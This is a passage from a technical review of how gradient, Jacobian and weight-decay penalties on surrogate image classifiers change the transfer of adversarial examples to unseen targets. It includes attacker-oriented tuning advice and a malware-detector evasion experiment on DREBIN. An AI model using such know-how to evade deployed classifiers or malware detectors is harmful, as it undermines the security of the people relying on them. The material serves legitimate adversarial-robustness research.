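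Their argument that the penalty lowers curvature is also weakest for confident models. They approximate the input Hessian by the outer product of the gradient with itself, whose largest eigenvalue is $\|g\|^2$. In the logistic model, the true curvature at margin $m$ is $e^m$ times that value, or about 148 times at a margin of 5.

Doubling the weights shortens the gradient only on images that the model already classifies correctly with some confidence. For a small increase in the weights, the margin must be above about 1.28. On a misclassified image, larger weights make the gradient longer, and one such image can outweigh the reduction on many others. If 100 training images have a margin of 5 and one has a margin of −1, doubling the weights raises the total of the gradient norms from 2.8 to 3.5. When a large network fits every training image, only something like weight decay stops the weights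 from growing.

The loophole makes the penalty mostly useless to an attacker. Doubling the weights of a two-class model, like halving its logits, does not change the image that a direction- or sign-based attack produces. With more classes, the gradient is a sum of one direction per wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. Higher confidence concentrates the sum on the most likely wrong class, which can change the gradient's direction.

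Rounding error can also make the attack fail when the surrogate is very confident. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds a probability of $1 - 10^{-8}$ to 1. If the software computes the gradient from the difference between the true class's probability and 1, the gradient is exactly zero at margins above about 17. The attack then returns the original image, because the sign of zero is zero.

Ross and Doshi-Velez encountered this underflow with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's probabilities. Training divides the logits by a temperature, here 50, but the finished network does not, so its margins become fifty times as large. On MNIST and notMNIST, a similar dataset of letters in various fonts, the one-step attack on distilled networks usually returned the clean image, so its outputs did not fool any network. Perturbations crafted on other networks did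 fool the distilled ones, and so did a targeted attack, because the loss for a wrong class keeps a large gradient when the model is confident. An attacker can avoid the underflow by choosing a target class or by differentiating the logits themselves.

Networks trained with the penalty do not seem to have relied on the loophole. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their penalized networks gave the wrong classes higher probabilities than ordinary networks did. Finlay and Oberman measured the gradient of a different quantity, the gap between the highest wrong-class output and the true-class output. With the stronger Euclidean penalty on CIFAR-10, the gradient's mean length fell from 3.05 to 0.35, and the largest length they found fell from 122 to 1.33. Scaling up the weights should have raised the maximum, because it makes the gap change more steeply at images near a decision boundary.

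Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried a version of the penalty that closes the loophole by replacing the true label with equal probabilities for all classes before taking the gradient. In the logistic model, doubling the weights would then raise the penalty from 0.99 to 2.0. On their street-number images, this version was less sensitive to $\lambda$, but it gave slightly lower accuracy under attack than ordinary double backpropagation and sometimes destabilized training. This suggests that the loophole was not a serious problem in these networks.

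### Transfer from penalized networks and to them

Ross and Doshi-Velez were looking for a defence, but they attacked every model with examples crafted on every other model, so their experiments also cover penalized surrogates. They trained small networks with two convolutional layers on MNIST, notMNIST and SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs. For each dataset, they compared an undefended network with networks trained by distillation, adversarial training and double backpropagation. They chose the penalty strength that made the network most resistant to transferred attacks while keeping at least 97% of its accuracy on clean validation images.

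One-step examples made with the penalized network as the surrogate fooled all the other networks about as well as they fooled the penalized network itself. Its targeted examples also fooled every network at a budget of 0.4 on MNIST, while those from the adversarially trained network that fooled one of the two defended networks mostly failed on the other. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggested that gradient regularization might therefore be useful as an attack as well as a defence.

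Examples from the other networks mostly failed against the penalized network. It resisted them better than any other network at large budgets, although adversarial training was sometimes slightly ahead at budgets up to 0.3. The first-order formula predicts this resistance from the target's smaller gradient alone, so it is not evidence of how good a surrogate the penalized network makes. Gradient alignment cannot explain why transfer worked in one direction and not in the other, because the cosine between two gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate.

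The surrogate result is hard to extend to photographs because the perturbation budgets are so large. A budget of 0.3 is about 77/255, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, and a perturbation that large can make one digit look like another. Ross and Doshi-Velez showed eleven people images from two targeted attacks. On MNIST, they judged that 16.4% of the examples crafted on a penalized network looked most like the attacker's chosen digit, against 2.0% for an ordinary network. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The sample was small, and the attacks differed from the one-step attack in the main transfer test. Still, if an attack makes a 3 look much like an 8, other networks that classify it as an 8 are not making much of a mistake, and part of the apparent transfer is just agreement about what the image now shows.

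### Penalizing a surrogate that is already trained

Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023) deliberately applied the idea to surrogates, at ordinary budgets, in *LRS* (Lipschitz Regularized Surrogate). A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function can change per unit of distance. The attacker fine-tunes a trained network for ten epochs (passes through the training data) with a penalty on the squared input gradient (LRS-1), the squared input Hessian (LRS-2), or both (LRS-F).

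The argument for LRS-1 is that if the loss changes slowly around an adversarial example, nearby points will also have a high loss, so a target with a slightly different loss surface is likely to be fooled too. That can't be the whole explanation, since shrinking all the logits would also make the loss change more slowly without helping a two-class attack. The argument for LRS-2 is more direct, since lower curvature makes the surrogate behave more like a linear model.

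Both penalties rely on finite differences. LRS-1 uses the same quotient as Finlay and Oberman, but takes the unscaled sign of the gradient as its direction. The quotient therefore approximates the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm, although Wu and colleagues write the penalty with the Euclidean norm. In effect, LRS-1 takes a small fast-gradient-sign step and penalizes the rise in loss. With their ImageNet setting of $h = 0.01$, the step moves each pixel by about 2.6/255, nearly a third of the perturbation budget of the later attack.

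LRS-2 compares the gradients at the two ends of a step:

$$\left\|\frac{\nabla_x L(x + hd) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h}\right\|^2$$

This measures how the gradient changes along one direction, which need not be the direction of greatest curvature. Since the term contains gradients, updating the weights still requires double backpropagation. The finite difference only avoids a third round of differentiation. Wu and colleagues set $h = 1.5$, which is odd for images whose pixels run from 0 to 1, because the formula as printed then compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a point far outside the range of real images. Rescaling the direction to unit length would make the value reasonable, but the formula does not include that step.

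They tested a DenseNet surrogate on CIFAR-10 against five targets, and a ResNet-50 surrogate on ImageNet against ten. The ImageNet test used 5,000 images that every target classified correctly. All attacks were untargeted PGD. These are the average transfer success rates across the targets, recomputed from the individual results because some of the printed averages are up to 0.9 points too high:

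| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.8% | 64.9% | 27.7% |
| LRS-1 | 58.9% | 91.6% | 63.7% |
| LRS-2 | 64.4% | 93.7% | 66.9% |
| LRS-F | 68.9% | 95.5% | 69.6% |

The gradient penalty alone accounts for most of the gain. On ImageNet it adds 36 points, and combining it with the curvature penalty adds another six. Attack success rose on hard targets as well as easy ones. With LRS-F, it rose from 12.8% to 52.4% against PNASNet, the most resistant of the ten.

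Most rival methods change how the attacker crafts the example, for instance by averaging gradients over altered copies of the image or adding a smoothness term to the crafting step. ILA++, the best of those Wu and colleagues tested on ImageNet, averaged 62.9%, so LRS-1 with plain PGD did only slightly better. But the attacker can combine these methods with LRS. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, replacing the original surrogate with an LRS-F one raised the success of three such methods by 30 to 34 points.

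Wu and colleagues also varied the penalty strength and the step size on CIFAR-10. The gains over a surrogate with $\lambda = 0$ held across a fairly wide range of both. They advise against very large steps because they make the finite difference a poor approximation.

The weak point is that the main results do not give the clean accuracy of the fine-tuned surrogates. The ImageNet penalty is strong. With $\lambda = 5$ and $h = 0.01$, an image whose loss rises by 0.01 over the small step adds 5 to the training objective, while guessing uniformly among the 1,000 classes would give a loss of 6.9. The fine-tuned surrogates may therefore be noticeably less accurate than the originals. That would not make the attack less useful, but it is unclear whether the penalty would help as much if it were weak enough to preserve accuracy.

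Wu and colleagues' measurements confirm that the surrogates became less steep. They searched around each image for the largest change in the model's output per unit of distance. LRS-F cut the average of this maximum from 5.5 to 0.6 for the CIFAR-10 surrogate and from 977 to 50 for the ImageNet one. They also tracked the loss of the crafted examples on a DenseNet surrogate and a ResNet-18 target. Examples crafted after fine-tuning reached a lower loss on the surrogate and a higher one on the target, whereas a general increase in the attack's strength would have raised both. The perturbations must therefore have moved in directions that suited the target better. Wu and colleagues did not measure the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients, so the improvement could have come from better alignment at the clean image or from a straighter path after it.

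## Jacobian penalties

A network can satisfy an input-gradient penalty by becoming more confident, even while its logits change faster with each pixel. A Jacobian penalty closes this loophole because it acts on the logits before the loss combines them into one number. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, add the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian $J$ to the loss at each training image:

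$$L(x, y) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|J(x)\|_F^2, \qquad \|J(x)\|_F^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{C}\|\nabla_x z_k(x)\|^2$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $C$ is the number of classes. In a linear model the Jacobian is the weight matrix, so this penalty is the same as weight decay, but in a deep network the two differ.

Training needs double backpropagation, as with the input-gradient penalty, but the first backward step takes more compute. Backpropagation differentiates one number at a time, so the loss needs a single backward pass, while the $C$ logits need one each. Computing the exact penalty therefore takes 10 backward passes on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet.

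### One random direction instead of every class

Hoffman and colleagues replace these passes with one. For each image, they draw a random unit vector $v$ with one entry per class, where every direction is equally likely. The weighted sum of logits $v \cdot z$ is a single number, so one backward pass gives its derivative with respect to the pixels, $J^\top v$. They square the length of this derivative and multiply the result by $C$.

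On average this gives exactly the right answer:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[C\,\|J^\top v\|^2\right] = C\,\mathrm{tr}\left(JJ^\top\,\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\right) = \mathrm{tr}(JJ^\top) = \|J\|_F^2$$

The middle step uses $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] = I/C$. The off-diagonal entries average to zero because each entry of $v$ is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the others are. The diagonal entries are equal by symmetry and add up to 1, the squared length of $v$.

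In the two-pixel classifier the squared norm is 7. The direction (1, 0) gives an estimate of 10 and (0, 1) gives 4, while other directions give anything from 0.3 to 13.7, so a single estimate can be far off. Hoffman and colleagues prove that the estimate's variance, divided by the square of the true value, is at most $2(C-1)/(C+2)$ for any network. With ten classes, the standard deviation can therefore be as large as 1.22 times the true value. Averaging over a batch of 100 images with similar norms reduces that maximum to about 12% of the true value, and every training step draws new directions.

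In their test on MNIST with batches of 100, using one random direction per image gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as standard training for that small network, and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the largest increase they saw. They credit a 2017 paper by Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori with using the same random projection earlier. Their own contribution was to analyse its error and test the resulting networks under attack.

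The estimate is unbiased only for the squared norm. Zhang and colleagues penalize the norm itself, and the square root of the estimate is too low on average. In the two-pixel example, it averages 2.43 instead of 2.65. Taking the square root after averaging over a batch removes most of this bias, but it also changes the penalty by giving more weight to images with large Jacobians.

### Jacobian penalties as a defence

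Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, had already used the penalty to make networks more robust. They add it in a second phase of training, once the network has reached high accuracy, so it also works on existing networks. They justify it by the distance to the nearest decision boundary. To first order, the shortest perturbation that changes a correct answer has a length of at least

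$$\frac{\min_{k \neq y}\,(z_y - z_k)}{\sqrt{2}\,\|J\|_F}$$

In the two-pixel example this gives 0.214, just below the true distance of 0.222. A smaller Jacobian guarantees a larger distance as long as the gaps between the logits don't shrink with it.

The Jacobian norm also includes changes that raise or lower every logit equally, which have no effect on the probabilities. These changes account for 0.5 of the 7 in the example. An earlier method, the cross-Lipschitz penalty, avoids this by penalizing the differences between the classes' gradients. With ten classes, it uses 45 differences, while the Jacobian penalty uses ten gradients. Jakubovitz and Giryes report better robustness from the Jacobian penalty, which also takes less compute.

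They also measured how the Jacobian changes when an attack moves an MNIST image just across a decision boundary. The average norm rose from 0.14 to 0.188 in an undefended network and from 0.0315 to 0.055 in a network trained with the penalty, where it stayed much smaller but grew by a larger proportion. In an adversarially trained network, it barely changed, from 0.141 to 0.143. This constancy should matter more to an attacker than a small norm. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the perturbations differed in length between networks and the norm does not measure changes in the Jacobian's direction.

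Hoffman and colleagues measured the norm on test images for small networks, using $\lambda = 0.01$ throughout:

| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST Jacobian norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
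| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

The Jacobian penalty cut the norm by a factor of about 30 on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. It lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and did not lower it on MNIST.

They attacked the penalized networks but did not use them as surrogates. In one illustration, adversarial examples from an unprotected network failed to fool a penalized one, which would be expected from the target's smaller gradients alone. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) warns that small Jacobians can give a false sense of security. It predicts transfer from both the size of two models' Jacobians and the cosine similarity between them.

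### From the Jacobian to the gradient and curvature of the loss

The cross-entropy loss connects the Jacobian to the two quantities that determine the path of an attack. Let $p$ be the vector of class probabilities, and write the true label as a vector $y$ with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is $p - y$, so by the chain rule the input gradient is

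$$g = J^\top(p - y)$$

Differentiating once more gives the input Hessian. In a network with ReLU units, where the logits themselves have no curvature at almost every image, it is

$$H = J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. This is called the Gauss–Newton form of the Hessian.

These formulas bound both quantities. The vector $p - y$ has length at most $\sqrt{2}(1 - p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class, and the matrix between the two Jacobians has no eigenvalue above ½. It follows that

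$$\|g\| \le \sqrt{2}\,(1 - p_y)\,\|J\|_F, \qquad \|H\| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|J\|_F^2$$

The curvature bound falls with the square of the Jacobian norm. The unregularized CIFAR-10 network above has an average norm of 115.1, and the curvature at an image with that norm could be as high as 6,600. The penalty reduces the average norm to 4.0, where the curvature could be no higher than 8.

A small input gradient does not imply a small Jacobian, since a confident network can have a tiny input gradient and a large Jacobian. Even for an uncertain network, the gradient is only one weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. A targeted attack on class $t$ uses a different sum, $J^\top(p - e_t)$, where $e_t$ is the one-hot vector for class $t$. The Jacobian penalty limits the gradient for every label at once.

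### Why the two penalties can produce different surrogates

In the two-class logistic model, with margin $m$ and weights $w$, the gradient has length $\sigma(-m)\|w\|$ and the curvature is $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)\|w\|^2$. The normalized curvature is therefore

$$\frac{\|H\|}{\|g\|} = \sigma(m)\,\|w\|$$

The factor $\sigma(m)$ is the probability of the true class and rises from ½ at the decision boundary towards 1, so higher confidence never lowers the normalized curvature. The Jacobian penalty limits this curvature because $\|w\|$ is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|J\|_F$.

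But the gradient in this model never changes direction, because that takes at least three classes. Suppose an image's true class A has a constant logit of 6, while the logits of B and C are $6u$ and $3v$, where $u$ and $v$ are the changes to two pixels. At the original image, B and C are equally likely and the gradient points along (2, 1). After a step of length 0.5 along it, B is much more likely than C and the gradient has turned 23 degrees towards B.

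Raising A's logit from 6 to 10 makes the starting gradient 54 times shorter, which would lower an input-gradient penalty, but the gradient still turns by the same 23 degrees. Dividing all three logits by 3 also divides the Jacobian by 3, and the gradient then turns by only 12 degrees. With a smaller Jacobian, the balance between the wrong classes shifts more slowly as the image changes, so the attack stays closer to its original direction.

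A network can also lower the Jacobian penalty simply by shrinking its logits. *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (2022), which studies how well networks adapt to new tasks after training, has to assume that the last layer's weights stay above a minimum size. Otherwise the penalty might act on the last layer alone and leave the features beneath it unchanged. An attacker would gain little from such a surrogate, because dividing an ordinary network's logits by a constant before computing the loss would have the same effect without retraining. The ordinary loss discourages this shrinking, since smaller logits mean lower confidence.

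This explanation of why the two surrogates might differ has not been confirmed by measurement. Srinivas and colleagues found that the input-gradient penalty can also straighten a network, cutting normalized curvature to a third. Zhang and colleagues compare the two penalties by raw curvature, which confidence also lowers, so their measurements cannot test the explanation.

### The proof that a small Jacobian gives a small gradient

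Zhang and colleagues support the Jacobian penalty with the proposition that the input gradient under cross-entropy loss goes to zero as the Jacobian norm does. This follows directly from $g = J^\top(p - y)$. But the inequality for $\|g\|$ is more informative than the limit, because it also applies to the moderate Jacobian norms of accurate networks.

Their step from a small gradient to low curvature, which approximates the Hessian by the outer product $gg^\top$, is weaker. There is an exact relation between the two matrices, but it requires an average over labels drawn from the model's own probabilities:

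$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p}\left[(p - y')(p - y')^\top\right] = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

Multiplying by $J^\top$ on the left and $J$ on the right gives the Gauss–Newton Hessian. The approximation keeps only the true label's contribution, but for a confident model nearly all the curvature comes from the other labels. The approximation is therefore 148 times too small in the logistic model with a margin of 5.

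The Jacobian penalty does not need this step, because the bound $\|H\| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|J\|_F^2$ relates the Jacobian directly to the curvature. The theoretical case for the Jacobian penalty is therefore stronger than the one Zhang and colleagues make, while the case for the input-gradient penalty depends on the approximation. In their measurements, both penalties lowered raw curvature more than the weight-space regularizers they tested.

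The direct bound holds only inside one linear piece of a ReLU network, and the penalty acts only at training images, so the formula allows the network to be flat at those images and steep between them. Jakubovitz and Giryes measured growth between clean and attacked images, which shows that the penalty's effect weakens with distance, although much of it remained in their network.

### How strong the penalty should be

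A classifier has to change its logits between images of different classes, and a strong penalty discourages this change. For example, suppose two training images from opposite classes are at a distance of 1 from each other, and a linear classifier has its decision boundary halfway between them. With the squared penalty, the best such classifier gives each image's true class a probability of 0.94 at $\lambda = 0.01$, 0.76 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.56 at $\lambda = 1$. It still classifies both images correctly at $\lambda = 1$, but its probabilities are close to the 0.5 it would give without learning from the labels. In a real dataset, the images closest to another class need the steepest change, so an underfitted network is likely to misclassify them first.

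A defender can base the penalty's strength on the expected attack budget. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) shows that the loss plus a Jacobian penalty is an approximate upper bound on the loss under attack, where the penalty's strength grows with the attacker's budget. For cross-entropy and a Euclidean budget $\epsilon$, the first-order bound above gives a strength of $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$ on the unsquared Jacobian norm. An attacker training a surrogate has no such rule, because the surrogate does not need to withstand attacks.

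The right penalty coefficient also depends on the dataset and on how the software scales the pixels. Hoffman and colleagues could typically double the distance to the nearest adversarial example without losing much accuracy. They used a coefficient of 0.01 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but tried only 0.0001 to 0.001 on ImageNet, where the squared norm adds up the gradients of 1,000 logits instead of ten.

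Zhang and colleagues tried Jacobian penalty strengths of 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a range of four orders of magnitude. They varied the strength of the input-gradient penalty only from 0.1 to 1. For their main comparison, they chose a Jacobian strength of 0.0001. In the run for which they list accuracy, the surrogate trained at this strength reached 94.46%, compared with 94.40% for standard training, so there is no sign of underfitting at this setting.

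The penalty is very weak. By the defender's rule, it would suit a Euclidean budget of about 0.00007, whereas 8/255 per pixel allows up to 1.74. It is also about 400 times weaker than Hoffman and colleagues' penalty at the final norm of their CIFAR-10 network, though this comparison is rough because the networks differ so much. A weak penalty can still matter late in training. The surrogate classifies every training image correctly, so its ordinary loss is probably close to zero, and even a small extra term can then affect which of many accurate solutions training reaches.

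The sweep tested no penalty strengths between 0.0001 and 0.01, and the best strength for transfer could lie in that range. An attacker who moves to another dataset or architecture would have to search again, checking clean accuracy to detect underfitting and estimating transfer to the hidden target by testing on other models of their own.

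## Weight decay

Weight decay needs no derivatives with respect to the image, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of training. It simply shrinks every weight a little at each step:

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w L(w_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of a training step) and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss. Image classifiers commonly use some weight decay already, so an attacker mostly has to decide how much to use.

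### A linear surrogate

In a linear model, where weight decay is the same as a squared Jacobian penalty, shrinking the finished weights would not redirect an attack. But decay during training also changes which direction the weights take. For logistic regression with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and margins $m_i$, the trained weights satisfy

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(-m_i)\,y_i x_i$$

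so each training image pulls on the weights in proportion to $\sigma(-m_i)$, the probability the model gives to the wrong class. Under strong decay the margins are all close to zero and every image pulls about equally, so the weights point along the difference between the class averages. Under weak decay the easy images have large margins and hardly pull at all, which leaves the direction to the few images nearest the boundary.

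Suppose class A has nine training images at (2, 0) and an unusual one at (0, 1), measured from the average image, and class B has the same images with the signs reversed. Very strong decay gives weights along (1.8, 0.1), and very weak decay gives weights along (1, 2). Both models classify every image correctly. Whether strong decay helps an attack to transfer depends on the target's training data. The table gives the cosine between the surrogate's and the target's gradients:

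| Target | Surrogate with very weak decay | Surrogate with very strong decay |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the unusual images | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Trained on the surrogate's images, with very weak decay | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Strong weight decay removes the influence of the unusual images on the surrogate. This improves transfer if the target was not trained on them, but hurts it if the target also learned from them.

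### Many layers

In a deep ReLU network the Jacobian is a product of weight matrices:

$$J = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1$$

Each $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that marks which units are on for a given image. Multiplying by $D_i$ cannot increase a matrix's Frobenius norm, so $\|J\|_F$ is at most the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. Weight decay limits the sum of the squares of those norms, which also limits their product.

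This bound is loose. For example, if three layers each pass 100 values through unchanged, each weight matrix has a Frobenius norm of 10 and the bound is 1,000, but the Jacobian is the identity matrix, whose norm is also 10. A layer can also have large weights in a direction that the next layer maps to zero, so decay penalizes weights that have no effect on the Jacobian.

Depth changes the effect of weight decay even without ReLU units. In a two-layer linear network with enough hidden units, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces a given Jacobian $J$ is twice the sum of $J$'s singular values (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions). A squared Jacobian penalty is the sum of their squares. Weight decay therefore tends to eliminate weak directions entirely, while the Jacobian penalty mostly shrinks strong ones.

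Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, bound how far an example crafted on several surrogates at once falls short of the most transferable one possible. The bound tightens as the product of Frobenius norms shrinks. They recommend simpler surrogates when the surrogates overfit. However, halving every weight in a three-layer ReLU network without biases divides both the product and the logits by eight, while leaving the direction of the logits' gradients unchanged. The bound can therefore tighten without any change in an attack that follows those gradients.

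To test their theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks with decay strengths of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 and attacked a ResNet-18 with groups of them. On CIFAR-10, disagreement about the crafted images fell during the attack among convolutional networks with weak decay and rose among those with strong decay. According to the theory, disagreement among surrogates should help transfer, but it measured only about a tenth of the loss, so this effect of decay probably matters little.

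How far decay reduces the Jacobian in practice depends on the optimizer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with K-FAC, an optimizer that rescales each step by an estimate of curvature in weight space. These are the squared Jacobian norms at the end of training:

| Optimizer | VGG16, no decay | VGG16, decay | ResNet32, no decay | ResNet32, decay |
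|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 564 | 142 | 2,765 | 1,074 |
| K-FAC | 498 | 51 | 2,115 | 64 |

Weight decay divides the norm (the square root of these figures) by 2.0 and 1.6 with SGD, and by 3.1 and 5.7 with K-FAC. Hoffman and colleagues' Jacobian penalty divided the norm by nearly 30 on CIFAR-10, though in a smaller network.

K-FAC does better because its rescaling changes what the decay penalizes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues show that decay with this optimizer acts approximately as a penalty on the average squared size of the network's outputs. For a linear network without constant terms, the output is $Jx$. If the inputs have mean zero and identity covariance, then

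$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jx\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\left(J^\top J\;\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\right) = \|J\|_F^2$$

so the Jacobian penalty reappears, multiplied by a factor that depends only on depth. The proof does not cover networks with ReLU units, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the quantity K-FAC penalizes correlated strongly with the Jacobian norm in those too.

### Batch normalization

Most modern convolutional networks contain batch normalization, which makes the Jacobian independent of the scale of the weights that come before it. Batch normalization takes each unit's values across a batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If a unit produces 2, 4 and 6 for three images, normalization turns these into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Halving the weights that feed the unit gives 1, 2 and 3, which normalize to the same three numbers. Weight decay can therefore shrink those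 weights by any factor without changing the network's function or its Jacobian.

Yet decay still improves such networks. With batch normalization and SGD, Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured a rise in a ResNet32's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.6% to 77.7%. They attribute nearly all of this to the effective learning rate. When only the direction of a weight vector matters, a training step turns it by an amount proportional to

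$$\frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}$$

Halving the weights quadruples how far each step turns the weight vector, because the gradient with respect to the weights doubles and the vector is half as long. Without decay, the weights grew and the effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs, whereas with decay it stayed roughly constant between the scheduled cuts.

Two experiments support this account. Applying decay only to the layers with batch normalization, where it should have no direct effect on the function the network computes, gave most of the benefit, while applying it only to the last layer gave little. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained a network without decay but rescaled its weights after every epoch to match the norms of a network trained with decay. This closed almost all of the accuracy gap, and adding decay to the last layer closed the rest.

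In a surrogate with batch normalization, more weight decay mainly makes the steps through weight space larger and noisier. The last layer has no normalization after it, so decay does restrain its weights, but making them uniformly smaller only shrinks the logits, which helps an attacker little.

### Digits and malware

The best evidence that decay helps transfer comes from models without this complication. Demontis and colleagues trained a weakly and a strongly regularized version of five kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, choosing settings that gave similar clean accuracy:

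| Classifier | Weak regularization | Strong regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine (SVM) | C = 100 | C = 0.01 |
| SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel | C = 100 | C = 1 |
| Logistic regression | C = 10 | C = 1 |
| Ridge classifier | α = 1 | α = 10 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units | decay 0 | decay 0.01 |

An SVM finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, and the RBF kernel lets that boundary curve. $C$ weights training errors relative to the penalty, so a smaller $C$ means stronger regularization, whereas $\alpha$ multiplies the penalty directly. The linear SVM, logistic regression and ridge classifier are all linear in the pixels, so in most of this experiment weight decay is exactly a Jacobian penalty. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, served only as targets because they have no gradient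 to use in an attack.

The attack maximized the surrogate's error within Euclidean budgets of up to 5. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, budgets of 1, 2 and 5 correspond to about 9/255, 18/255 and 46/255 per pixel. Demontis and colleagues found that examples had to move farther to fool a strongly regularized surrogate, so an attacker who stopped at the surrogate's decision boundary instead of using the whole budget would get different and less confident examples.

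As weight decay in the neural network increased, its average input gradient shrank and it made fewer errors under direct attack. Within each kind of classifier, the strongly regularized version also had smaller gradients. Attacks crafted on the strongly regularized versions transferred better on average, most visibly at a budget of 2, and these surrogates' gradients were on average better aligned with the targets'. Alignment correlated with the share of a direct attack's damage that the transferred attack achieved.

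The advantage was consistent. Demontis and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten splits of the data and counted how often the strongly regularized surrogate won. For every kind of classifier, the p-value at a budget of 1 was below 0.01. With ten repetitions, a two-sided binomial test gives a value that low only if the same side wins all ten. The test doesn't account for the size of each win, so it doesn't measure how much an attacker gains.

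They ran a similar comparison on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps with 5,000 yes-or-no features each. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but not remove any. The network with weight decay (0.005 this time) again transferred better than the one without, with a p-value of 0.02, which corresponds to nine wins out of ten.

These experiments compare only two strengths of weight decay for each classifier, and for the neural network the weaker strength is zero. They are good evidence that some decay gives better transfer than none, but they can't show whether transfer keeps improving as decay increases or peaks at an intermediate strength.

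### A sweep on CIFAR-10

Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, tested a much wider range of decay strengths on modern networks. They trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 surrogates on CIFAR-10 with seven strengths from 0.000005 to 0.005. The ten targets were convolutional networks of various designs, all trained with a decay of 0.0005. The attack started from images that every target classified correctly and took 50 small steps within a perturbation limit of 4/255.

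Increasing weight decay did not generally improve transfer. For the ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 surrogates, average transfer success peaked at a weight decay of 0.0005, the value used for the targets. The ResNet-18 surrogate did best with a lower value. Gubri and colleagues suggest that lighter regularization lets this smaller network better imitate the complexity of larger targets. They contrast this with SAM, where stronger regularization produced better surrogates.

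The sweep has only one surrogate for each combination of network and decay strength, so it gives no estimate of how much the results vary from run to run. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, they trained each surrogate three times to estimate this variation. A difference between neighbouring strengths in the sweep could be chance, and the ResNet-18 exception is based on a single series of seven networks.

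### Reasons for the disagreement

Part of the conflict disappears when the decay strengths are compared by how much they shrink the weights. In this training recipe, a decay of 0.000005 would by itself shrink the weights by only about 10% over all 150 epochs. A decay of 0.0005 would shrink them by 18% in a single early epoch, and 0.005 would shrink them by 86%. In practice, the gradient of the loss counteracts this shrinkage, so the weights do not vanish. The lightest setting is thus close to no decay, and for the two larger networks the moderate setting beat it, just as decay beat no decay on the digits. The remaining disagreements are over the ResNet-18 and the advice of Demontis and colleagues to regularize surrogates strongly.

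Underfitting could explain why transfer fell when weight decay rose above 0.0005, since a surrogate that has not learned the classes well is a poor model of any target. The strongest setting in the sweep is ten times the standard value, and Gubri and colleagues do not report the clean accuracies that would show whether the surrogates underfit. But underfitting is a less plausible explanation for the ResNet-18, which transferred better with weight decay below a value at which that architecture normally trains without trouble.

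The ResNets also have batch normalization, while the small digit networks, as described, do not. In the ResNets, weight decay acts largely as a control on the learning rate, and transfer is sensitive to the learning rate. Gubri and colleagues found that a ResNet-50's transfer to each of ten CIFAR-10 targets was highest within five epochs of the first tenfold cut in the learning rate and lower by the end of training. This would explain why increasing decay does not have the same effect as increasing smoothing, but not why transfer peaks at the targets' own decay value.

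Matching the target's recipe is one possible explanation, but 0.0005 is also a standard setting for accurate CIFAR-10 networks. Since every target used it, we can't tell from the sweep whether the match or good training in general made the difference. On the digits, the targets included both weakly and strongly regularized models, and the strongly regularized surrogates still did better on average. Demontis and colleagues did find that matching helped in a different attack, poisoning, where the attacker plants crafted examples in the target's training data. The best surrogates for that attack generally had about the same level of regularization as the target.

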